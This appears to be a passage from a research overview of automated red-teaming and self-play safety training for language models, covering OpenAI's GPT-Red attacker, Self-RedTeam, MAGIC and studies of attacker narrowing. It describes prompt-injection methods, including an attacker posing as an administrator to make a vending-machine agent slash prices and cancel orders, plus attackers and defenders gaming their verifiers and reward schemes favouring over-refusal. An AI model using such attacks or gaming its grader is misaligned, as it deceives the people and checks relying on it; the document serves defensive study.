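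Wallace and colleagues tested the value of refining an attack, using an attacker that wasn't being trained. The attacker either refined one attack over a series of queries or made the same number of separate attempts. More queries helped in both cases, but refinement had a higher success rate, and its lead grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test many variations at once. It has more information about the model it attacks than most outside attackers would, which gives it an advantage over them.

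The attacker, GPT-Red, is allowed to change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Without such limits, it could succeed by rewriting parts of the system that no real attacker could reach. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules, such as those that are too long or don't fit the format of the tool's output. For jailbreaks, the system also rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for it to be translated or reworded, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

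These checks don't catch everything. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the defender was told to avoid certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. The attacker had exploited an ambiguity in the rule and its grader, and the defender had done nothing dangerous. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such cases, so some of the rise in an attacker's success rate during training may come from getting better at exploiting the verifier.

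**Converted tasks.** Most of the environments started as ordinary exercises for training a model's abilities, such as researching a question on the web, handling email or fixing a program. The system interrupts the exercise and lets the attacker edit something, such as a web page, before the defender reads it. Some attacks are images. An image that replaces a document must still contain the facts the user needs, so that the original task can still be solved.

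This produces realistic environments with little extra work. It also makes the idea of safety growing with capability somewhat more concrete, because developers can turn many of the exercises they create for a new skill into safety exercises too. However, an exercise is useful for safety only after someone decides what the attacker may change and what counts as harm.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this training the largest published safety run of its kind, but give no other measure of its size.

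### Trained attackers and varied defenders

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model with query access, and a model that trained along with the defender. They measured robustness, the share of attacks a defender resists, on direct injections kept out of training. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is good evidence that training the attacker makes the defender more robust than better search alone does, at least against direct injections.

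During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then rose again as the attacker found another. Its attacks began as simple attempts to override instructions and later became more elaborate. To check that the attacker wasn't just cycling through the same strategies, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of it against both earlier and later defenders. Later versions did better against nearly all of them. Attackers trained against fixed defenders improved mainly against those defenders and did worse against others.

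The number of defenders also seems to matter. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often concentrated on a narrow class of attacks, a problem called strategy collapse. Wallace and colleagues found that a population of defenders, especially ones with different strengths, pushed the attacker to look for each one's weakness. A method that works on one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker does better if it examines each defender before attacking.

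They illustrate this with an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. Many attacks that had worked on one defender failed when replayed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. But this test doesn't include an attacker trained against a single defender for comparison, and Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments. Training against a population of defenders plausibly helps, but they haven't shown how much it helps or how many defenders it takes.

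### How well GPT-Red attacks

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and several other AI companies, describe the competition.

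The defender was GPT-5.1, an older model that OpenAI had not trained against strong automated attackers. GPT-Red could also query the defender. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without query access, it did about as well as the humans, and it did substantially better once it had access. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from searching and part from training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

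In another test, GPT-Red attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This was a single case, and the simulation closely resembled the real system, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work outside it.

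In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red also succeeded at harder ones where GPT-5.5 failed.

### What it did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5.6, on attacks generated by GPT-Red, which had already finished its own training. GPT-Red had co-evolved earlier with its practice opponents, but it didn't co-evolve with GPT-5.6 in the strict sense, because GPT-Red's weights no longer changed in response to the model it was attacking. Co-evolution also happens more slowly from one release to the next, as OpenAI had trained several previous models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

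The table gives OpenAI's own measurements. "Resisted" means that the attack failed.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red, with query access, in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% succeeded |
| Hardest held-out sets of indirect injections | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 100% resisted, after correction of one grading error |
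| Direct injections by GPT-Red | About 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

For one of their hardest test sets, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This shows whether training on weak attacks helps against strong ones, though both halves come from the same attacker. They also kept some groups of tasks out of training, including all of agentic coding, in which the model uses many tools to work on software. On the held-out set where the model did worst, nearly half the attacks succeeded, although some were counted as successes only because of grading errors.

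The result below 4% can't be compared directly with the earlier 84%, because it is an average over all attempts, whereas the 84% was the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one successful attack. OpenAI ran the exercise without the additional safeguards its products have, which makes the model look more vulnerable than the complete system. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a rate of about 3.8% adds up over many attempts. A thousand attempts would produce around 38 successes.

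OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities didn't suffer and that the model didn't gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests, though OpenAI designed the over-refusal tests itself. The comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways, and not with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

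### Outside checks and the "flywheel"

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the results come from OpenAI's own evaluation and still need independent testing. It stresses that attacks through tools and outside content succeed more often than direct attacks, which matters because developers increasingly use these models as agents.

A comparison quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) is less favourable to OpenAI. On a benchmark of indirect injections, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, in 20.0% of cases. They succeeded in 20.8% of cases against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and in 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The quoted text appears to be from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so this check isn't independent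 either.

The 20.0% is consistent with OpenAI's result of below 4%, because 20% within 15 attempts would be only about 1.5% per attempt if attempts were independent. The more serious problem is the lack of improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, because GPT-5.6 was the first model to train on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. OpenAI reports gains over its earlier models in all its own evaluations. Training against GPT-Red may have protected GPT-5.6 mainly against the kinds of attacks GPT-Red makes, though one benchmark isn't enough to establish this.

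OpenAI believes it has started a "flywheel" for safety, in which today's models help make tomorrow's safer. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust GPT model to be a better opponent for the next attacker, which will in turn help train a still more robust model. Confirming this forecast would require an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 to find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed, and training on those weaknesses to protect the next model against other people's attacks as well.

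In its system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" and mentions new tests with its latest internal attackers. This is weak evidence for the flywheel, because OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques in general and because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections.

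## What game do the two sides play, and does its equilibrium mean safety?

OpenAI's flywheel depends on attackers and defenders continuing to make each other better. They could instead cycle without progress, or reach an equilibrium in which neither can improve. Two research groups have proved that a defender at the right kind of equilibrium responds safely to every attack. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where R²AI comes from, train two separate models in *MAGIC*.

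In the basic game, the attacker sends a prompt a, the defender gives a response y, and the verifier scores the pair with a number r between −1 and 1. Unsafe responses score −1 and safe ones score 0 or more. The defender receives r and the attacker receives −r, so one side gains exactly what the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Each side has a policy, which gives the probability of everything it might write. With A for the attacker's policy and D for the defender's, training looks for

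$$\min_{A}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A,\;y\sim D(a)}\big[r(a,y)\big]$$

The attacker tries to minimize the average score, and the defender tries to maximize it. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own policy.

### Why the defender needs harmless prompts

If every prompt is harmful, a defender can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Both groups therefore train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and penalise the defender for refusing the harmless ones. Wen and colleagues give the defender 1 point for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one. They add half a point when its choice between answering and refusing was right, and subtract half a point when it was wrong. The defender's reward comes to this:

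| Request | Refusal | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

A defender that refuses everything earns the maximum reward of 1.5 points per request when all requests are harmful. When half are harmless, it averages 1 point, while a defender that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests averages 1.5.

With these numbers, the defender should still refuse in doubtful cases. Suppose it thinks a request has probability q of being harmful, and it would answer a harmful request unsafely. Refusing earns 0.5 + q on average, and answering earns 1.5 − 3q. Refusing is better whenever q is above 0.25, so the defender should refuse even some requests that are almost three times as likely to be innocent as harmful. Doubling the half point to a full one would raise the threshold to one third.

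The harmless requests also have to be difficult. In both systems, the attacker rewrites some of them to look like attacks, and it gains if the defender refuses them. Without this, the defender can end up refusing harmless requests that look like attacks. Wen and colleagues trained a version of their defender on plain harmful requests, with no attacker. It still answered 99.6% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe. But when harmless requests were written in the style of a jailbreak, it answered only 49.6% of them, compared with 99.2% before training. The full system, trained with the attacker, answered 96.8% of them.

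Including harmless prompts in training doesn't always prevent over-refusal. Liu and colleagues included them when training Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless requests in jailbreak style that it answered still fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. Letting the model reason privately before responding raised the share to 85.2%, and further training on ordinary conversations raised it to 93.6%.

### One model on both sides

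Self-RedTeam gives a single model different instructions for each role. Training repeats five steps:

1. The system draws requests from a collection, half of them harmful and half harmless. It sends some straight to the defender and gives the others to the attacker.
2. The attacker thinks in private and rewrites its request. It loses reward if a harmful request has become harmless, or the reverse.
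3. The defender sees only the finished prompt, thinks in private as well, and responds.
4. WildGuard, a classifier that serves as the verifier, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles at once. The system compares attacks only with attacks and responses only with responses, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important.

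Using one model saves memory, and Liu and colleagues hope it will expose the model's own blind spots. However, safety training can carry over into the attacker's role. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, though with the Qwen models it almost never refused.

The paper's headline result differs between versions. The original abstract reports a 65.5% improvement on one benchmark. In the latest version, the attack success rate falls by an average of 36.43% across 11 safety benchmarks, compared with the models before training.

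Liu and colleagues' theorem has four premises. The verifier scores unsafe responses −1 and safe ones 0 or more. The defender can refuse any prompt, and a refusal scores 0. The attacker can send any prompt. The attacker's and defender's policies are at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. An attacker that sent only this prompt would give the defender a score of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average score is −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the two sides were not at equilibrium.

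The proof relies on blanket refusal, the policy that the harmless prompts are there to prevent. In the basic game, this policy can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only requests that deserve a refusal, and the defender would refuse any request, including those it never receives. Every exchange then scores 0. The attacker can't lower the score by sending something else, and the defender can't raise it by responding differently to the prompts it gets. This defender is safe because it never complies with a harmful request, but it is useless because it would refuse every harmless one too.

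To exclude this case, Liu and colleagues restrict the policies so that the attacker must still be able to produce harmless prompts and the defender must not refuse them. Nobody can impose such rules exactly on a neural network, so they add rewards and penalties during training. They argue that the result comes close to the equilibrium of the restricted game if the penalties are large enough.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* drops the zero-sum form, giving the attacker and the defender objectives that are not exact opposites. It trains them on comparisons between pairs of outputs instead of a score for each output, and suggests that this may make the verifier harder to exploit. Dropping the zero-sum form weakens the theory, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same average score, while some equilibria of other games can be worse than others.

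### MAGIC's stronger equilibrium

Wen and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' theorem ensures safety only on average. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Suppose a prompt gets a helpful answer worth 0.5 nine times out of ten, and an unsafe one worth −1 the tenth time. The defender's average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. An attacker that can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the flaw can remain at a Nash equilibrium even though a user might send the prompt.

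MAGIC uses a stricter condition, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. The attacker moves first and the defender replies. (In R²AI's game between its two defences, the slow defence moves first.) The defender's reply must be the best one for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends:

$$D^*(a)\in\arg\max_{D(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D(a)}\big[r_D(a,y)\big]\quad\text{for every } a$$

Here $D^*$ is the defender's policy at equilibrium and $r_D$ is its reward. Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, with a reward of 0 or more, so the highest reward available for any prompt is at least 0. A defender that sometimes gave a lower-reward reply could improve its average by giving the best one instead. At equilibrium, every reply it might give therefore earns the highest reward and is safe. In the example above, the defender would have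 to eliminate the one unsafe answer in ten.

This proof does not depend on the attacker, because a defender that gives the best-scoring reply to every prompt is safe by the verifier's standard, however it learned to do so. In practice, the attacker can help by finding prompts on which the defender still falls short.

MAGIC's attacker begins with supervised training, because an ordinary model often refused to write attacks. Wen and colleagues took a set of harmful requests rewritten with 20 different strategies and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write out reasoning that could have led to each rewrite. The attacker trained on these and on disguised harmless requests. The two models then take turns:

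- While the attacker is frozen, it writes one prompt for each request. The defender gives four responses, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average.
- While the defender is frozen, the attacker writes four versions of each request. The defender responds to each, and training favours the versions that did most damage.

The two sides alternate every 15 training steps, and training stops after 200 steps. Using separate models avoids the conflict in Self-RedTeam, where the same weights must get better at both causing harmful responses and preventing them, but it means training twice as many models. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial training and size.

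### Do the premises hold?

The assumption that every prompt has a safe reply is mostly reasonable for a chatbot, because it can refuse. For an agent, stopping may also do harm. If the payment assistant from the invoice example stops work on the day wages are due, the employees don't get paid. It could ask a person for help, but only if one is available in time.

**A correct verifier.** In both theorems, "safe" means that the verifier gave a score of at least 0. MAGIC's tests show how much can depend on the verifier being correct. Wen and colleagues tested models on the 320 plain harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, using two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard, the second of which had also been the verifier in training.

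| Model | Unsafe according to Qwen3Guard | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | about 25% | 25.6% |
| After training with MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard agreed before training, but afterwards GPT-4o found seven times as many unsafe responses. Wen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's more fine-grained and rigorous judgement. The defender may also have learned to write harmful responses that Qwen3Guard passes. Differences between the two test procedures could account for part of the gap, and GPT-4o also makes mistakes. The defender improved by both measures, but it is less safe than Qwen3Guard's figure suggests.

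Liu and colleagues have good evidence that their gains don't come merely from exploiting the verifier. They trained a second defender with Qwen3Guard as the verifier and tested it with WildGuard. This defender did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the defender trained with WildGuard. Attack success rates also fell in tests with other judges. However, the theorem requires a verifier that is right about every response the defender might give.

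*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the verifier as a third player, which learns to distinguish unsafe responses, simple refusals and useful guidance. This could correct mistakes as they appear. It also changes the scoring rule during training, whereas both theorems assume a fixed one.

**An attacker that can reach every relevant prompt.** Both attackers only rewrite requests from a fixed collection. They don't practise attacks through tools or documents, so neither would discover the fraudulent invoice. The defender also doesn't become safe against every attack they can reach. In one test by Wen and colleagues, attackers rewrote 600 harmful requests once each, with GPT-4o as the judge. MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded with 58% against the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and 9% against MAGIC's defender. An untrained attacker succeeded with 37.3% and 10.5%, respectively. The untrained attacker did slightly better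 against MAGIC's defender than the attacker that defender had trained with, although the difference is only nine requests. At the theorem's equilibrium, neither attacker would have succeeded with any request.

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues call computing the exact equilibrium "generally intractable" for large language models, and approximate it with alternating training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that earlier researchers found the group-comparison method, which MAGIC also uses, unstable when attacker and defender train together. The paper proposes a modified version.

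Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both report signs that training settles. In Self-RedTeam, the defender eventually gives harmless responses to nearly all of the attacker's attacks. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues test attackers and defenders from different stages against each other and conclude that the game reaches an equilibrium. But a high score against the current attacker may only show that the attacker is weak. After Self-RedTeam training, a 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful responses to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in a benchmark, which a defender at equilibrium would not do.

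For today's chatbots, then, only the premise that a safe reply exists comes close to holding. The measured failures also show that these defenders haven't reached the equilibrium, regardless of which other premise contributes most to them.

### Going round in circles

Training can also fail to converge while every round looks like progress. Suppose the company from the invoice example has a filter so small that training it on one kind of document weakens it on others. The attacker can hide its instruction in an invoice, a delivery note or a letter. The table gives invented success rates for each attack against three versions of the filter, each trained mainly on one of these document types.

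| Attack hidden in | Invoice filter | Delivery-note filter | Letter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Delivery note | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Letter | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The attacker starts with invoices, and the company trains the invoice filter. The attacker's best reply is the delivery note, which succeeds 90% of the time. The company trains the delivery-note filter, the attacker moves on to letters, and the company trains the letter filter. Invoices then work 90% of the time again, so the cycle repeats. As in rock–paper–scissors, each choice beats the opponent's last one, but no choice beats all the others.

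Suppose that a larger filter keeps what it has learned. After training on invoices, delivery notes and letters, it holds all three attacks to 10%, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. With either filter, the company's records for the first three rounds show each new attack succeeding 90% of the time before training and 10% after. Only testing old attacks on the latest filter reveals the difference. The small filter lets through 90% of the invoices and 50% of the delivery notes, while the large one lets through 10% of each. Judging by Wallace and colleagues' cross-evaluation of this kind, GPT-Red's skill did accumulate.

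The game with the small filter has an equilibrium in which each side chooses among its three options with equal probability and half the attacks succeed. The theorems don't apply to this game because they assume that a defender can learn the best reply to one prompt without worsening its replies to others. Real models lie between the small filter and the large one.

### Training against past opponents

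The usual remedy for cycling is to train against a mixture of past opponents. In fictitious play, each side chooses its best reply to the average of the other side's past choices. After the company has seen equal numbers of invoice and delivery-note attacks, the delivery-note filter lets through 30% of the mixture, the invoice filter 50% and the letter filter 70%, so the company chooses the delivery-note filter. Once invoices, delivery notes and letters each make up a third of past attacks, all three filters let through 50%, and the company gains nothing by switching filters in response to the latest attack. In zero-sum games with a finite number of options, the average of each side's choices is certain to approach an equilibrium, though this can take many rounds.

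The mixture helps by making training favor the larger filter, not by improving the small ones. Against letters alone, the letter filter and the larger filter both let through 10%, so training doesn't reward the larger one for still blocking the other attacks. Against all three, the small filters let through 50%, while the larger one still lets through 10%.

The double-oracle method chooses the mixture more carefully. Each side keeps a list of policies, and the method computes the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. It then finds each side's best reply to the other's mixture, from among all possible policies, and adds it to that side's list. It repeats these steps until neither side can improve. With invoices and delivery notes on the attacker's list, and the two matching filters on the company's, the equilibrium lets through 36.7% of attacks. Letters would succeed 76.7% of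 the time against this mixture of filters, so the attacker adds them. The process ends with all three attacks and all three filters on the lists, and an equilibrium that lets through 50% of attacks.

A language model has too many possible policies to list, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to the opponent's current mixture of policies. PSRO also measures how well each saved attacker does against each saved defender. If training misses a good attack, the process may stop too early, so a stable result doesn't prove that the two sides have reached an equilibrium.

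The computation needed rises quickly as each side saves more versions. Ten versions of each make 100 pairings, and adding one more to each side makes another 21. At 600 prompts per pairing, as in MAGIC's test, the first 100 pairings produce 60,000 responses for the verifier to judge. Every new policy also needs its own training run. For Self-RedTeam's small models, a run takes about two to four hours on four graphics processors. A run on the scale of GPT-Red takes much more computation, and few developers could afford a long series of them.

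The methods may also produce a mixture of defenders, when the company would rather deploy one. If the company picks a filter at random for each document, an attacker can keep trying until it gets a weak one. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. It may be better to keep the mixture of attackers and train a single defender against it.

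Neither Self-RedTeam nor MAGIC trains against a mixture of past opponents. OpenAI used a varied group of defenders for GPT-Red, but both sides trained at the same time, so this variety alone does not make a defender practise against attackers from earlier rounds.

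## Why do attackers narrow and training stall?

Training against past attackers is useful only if those attackers used different attacks. If the attacker in the invoice example finds one trick and spends ten rounds rewording it, training the assistant against all ten saved versions helps little more than training it against one. Training can also stall if one side becomes much stronger than the other.

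To measure an attacker's narrowing, or strategy collapse, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells. The grid combines 12 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations or false election information, with 10 styles, such as role play or technical jargon. An attacker has collapsed when a few cells dominate and

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120} < \tau, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

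Here $p_b$ is the share of attacks in cell b, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread. The ratio is 1 for an attacker that uses all 120 cells equally often, 0.52 for one that uses 12 cells equally often, and 0 for one that uses a single cell. Because the definition specifies only that the threshold τ lies between 0 and 1, the ratio can be used to compare attackers but not to determine which of them have collapsed.

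### When every attempt gets the same score

MAGIC, DACE and many similar systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It works like the earlier calculation with eight invoices, but usually also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores in the group vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. It is the weight of attempt $i$ in training, and it is negative when training makes the attempt less likely. Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

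Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks, each scored 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 4 succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
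| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails or every attack succeeds. Groups in which every attack fails become common once the defender is good. If each attack independently has a 25% chance of success, only 1% of groups contain no successes. That share rises to 44% when the chance is 5%, and to 85% when it is 1%.

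Researchers who studied co-evolution before language models call this disengagement. One side is so much stronger that it wins every contest, so the results no longer show which of the loser's attempts were better. A beginner who plays chess only against grandmasters has this problem, because they lose every game and can't tell from the results which of their openings was better.

Defenders can get stuck in the same way. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a defender on about 800 attacks that had all worked on the original model. For many of these attacks, nearly all of the defender's responses complied and scored 0, so GRPO had few differences in score to learn from. GRPO still raised the defender's refusal rate on these attacks from 0% to 48%. *CHASE* then sampled more varied responses from the defender and trained it to imitate its best refusals. If the defender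 produced no refusal to an attack, another model wrote one. Imitation works even when all of the defender's own responses are bad, but the good example then has to come from elsewhere.

Good examples are harder to find for an attacker. GPT-Red addresses this partly by taking into account how close a failed attack came to succeeding, and Wang and colleagues' attacker does so by rereading its failed attacks. Both methods use information that a score of 0 or 1 leaves out.

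### Where the narrowing starts

Unlike disengagement, which affects an attacker that keeps losing, narrowing can also affect one that keeps winning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reported a loss of variety when attacker and defender train together, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found the same in three new runs. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the attacker had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of its original diversity, while its success rate had continued to rise.

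To find the cause, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) ran three versions of the training loop for 24 iterations each. In every iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and got a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The defender trained after every second iteration in the co-trained version and never changed in the frozen version. The half-speed version differed from the co-trained one only in halving the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.

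Tava measured diversity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Diversity retention is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.5 means the attacks are half as far apart as they were before training. For the success rates in the table, Tava tested all three attackers on the original, untrained defender. The untrained attacker had succeeded against this defender 4.3% of the time.

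| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks, iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks, iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Tava considered six possible causes. The attacker narrowed soonest when the defender never changed, which counts against one of them, that training the defender leaves the attacker with fewer attacks that still work. Retention first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with the co-trained one, and by iteration 24 the two were about equal. In this experiment, updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it.

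Three other possible explanations are technical. Each update used at most 512 attacks, but selection is unlikely to have caused the narrowing, because these attacks were chosen at random and were as diverse as the rest. The narrowing also doesn't seem to depend on a few very large updates, because the half-speed attacker made only small updates over almost the whole run and still lost about 30% of its diversity. The third explanation is that the attacks grew from 221 characters on average to between 311 and 418, and longer texts may have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, diversity retention at iteration 24 rose to 0.68 for the co-trained attacker, 0.57 for the one with the frozen defender and 0.84 for the half-speed one. Length therefore explains part of the measured loss, about half of it for the half-speed attacker.

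The remaining two causes work together. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and a reward for success alone makes those attacks more common. New attacks that resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks, even against the frozen defender. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, both from the first iteration and in all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs.

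A simplified calculation shows how quickly attacks with a modest advantage can become dominant. In the middle of the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 35% of the time and other attacks 21%. If each iteration multiplied each group's share in proportion to its success rate, the more successful group would grow from 10% of attacks to 59% after five iterations and 95% after ten. In the actual run, the most common opening accounted for 7–16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83–88% in the last four iterations. The reward did not discourage this repetition, because the hundredth copy of an attack received as much reward as the first.

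Tava's evidence for this account is suggestive but not conclusive. Tava never changed the reward to see whether diversity would recover, and didn't measure whether updates made the successful attacks more probable. In the three earlier runs, there was almost no correlation between how overrepresented a kind of attack was among the successes and how much its share grew in the next iteration. The correlation was clearer in the new runs, between 0.30 and 0.65. It is also unclear why training the defender delays the narrowing. Resembling an earlier success helped an attack about as much right after a defender update as at other times, which suggests that the delay doesn't come from updates weakening the attacks that had just worked.

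Each version also ran only once, with a single random seed. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings until after iteration 2, yet by then their diversity retention already differed by 0.16. The co-trained version's 0.891 at iteration 12 was also unusually high compared with 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 in the three earlier co-trained runs. The frozen version's 0.496 is still well below all of these, but its attacker had made two extremely large updates at the start, which may have caused it to narrow sooner. The attacker narrowed in all six runs, so the finding that it narrows when rewarded only for success is fairly well supported, but the six-iteration delay is much less certain.

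The defender's updates were also small, and the attacker still succeeded with 57% to 65% of its training attacks in the last four iterations. More thorough defender training might have forced the attacker to change its approach. OpenAI tried to keep GPT-Red from narrowing by testing several different defenders at once, which Tava did not do.

### More successes, weaker attacks

In all three versions, the final attacker succeeded on each of the 26 test requests at least once in eight attempts, but it had lost between 30% and 48% of its diversity. A developer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady progress and missed this loss.

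Successful attacks can also become less harmful. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their attacker without examples of jailbreaks, and designed its reward to exclude attacks that get an answer but not a harmful one. The reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures whether the defender answered, and how convincingly and specifically, and the second measures whether the answer fulfils the original harmful request. An attack that gets a fluent answer to a harmless question might score 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Multiplying these scores gives 0.09, while averaging them would give 0.5.

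They ran three rounds, with these results for the attacker, averaged over two sets of harmful requests:

| Round | Attack success rate | Convincingness of the answers (1 to 5) | StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.22 |

The success rate counts any answer that isn't a refusal. StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, gives refusals 0 and scores other answers higher the more convincing and specific they are. Its average covers all attempts, so dividing it by the success rate gives the average score of a successful attack, which was 0.92 in the first round, 0.39 in the second and 0.29 in the third. The attacker succeeded 1.5 times as often in the third round as in the first, but its average score per attempt fell by more than half.

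If the invoice assistant answers a fraudulent request with general remarks about bank transfers, it hasn't refused, and a crude verifier would count the attack as a success. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while preserving the harmful intent. But the defender was changing too, and may just have become better at giving vague answers. The figures can't show whether the attacker got weaker or the defender got stronger. A multiplied reward reduces the reward for empty successes, but it doesn't help an attacker that can't find better ones.

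An attack success rate can rise because the attacker has become more skilful, because it repeats one attack that works, because the verifier accepts weaker results, or because the attacker has learned the quirks of the defender it trained against. Testing the attacker on defenders it never trained with can rule out the last explanation.

### DACE: a reward for neglected kinds of attack

Yu and colleagues ran such a test on MAGIC's attacker and on their own. DACE shares some authors with MAGIC and uses the same basic game and alternating training.

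In its initial supervised training, DACE's attacker also learns to name one of the 120 cells before rewriting the request in that cell's style. The system archives successful attacks, counts how many fall into each cell, and reuses old ones to train the defender.

The attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, plus a reward for the correct format and a coverage reward for attacks in cells that the archive has neglected:

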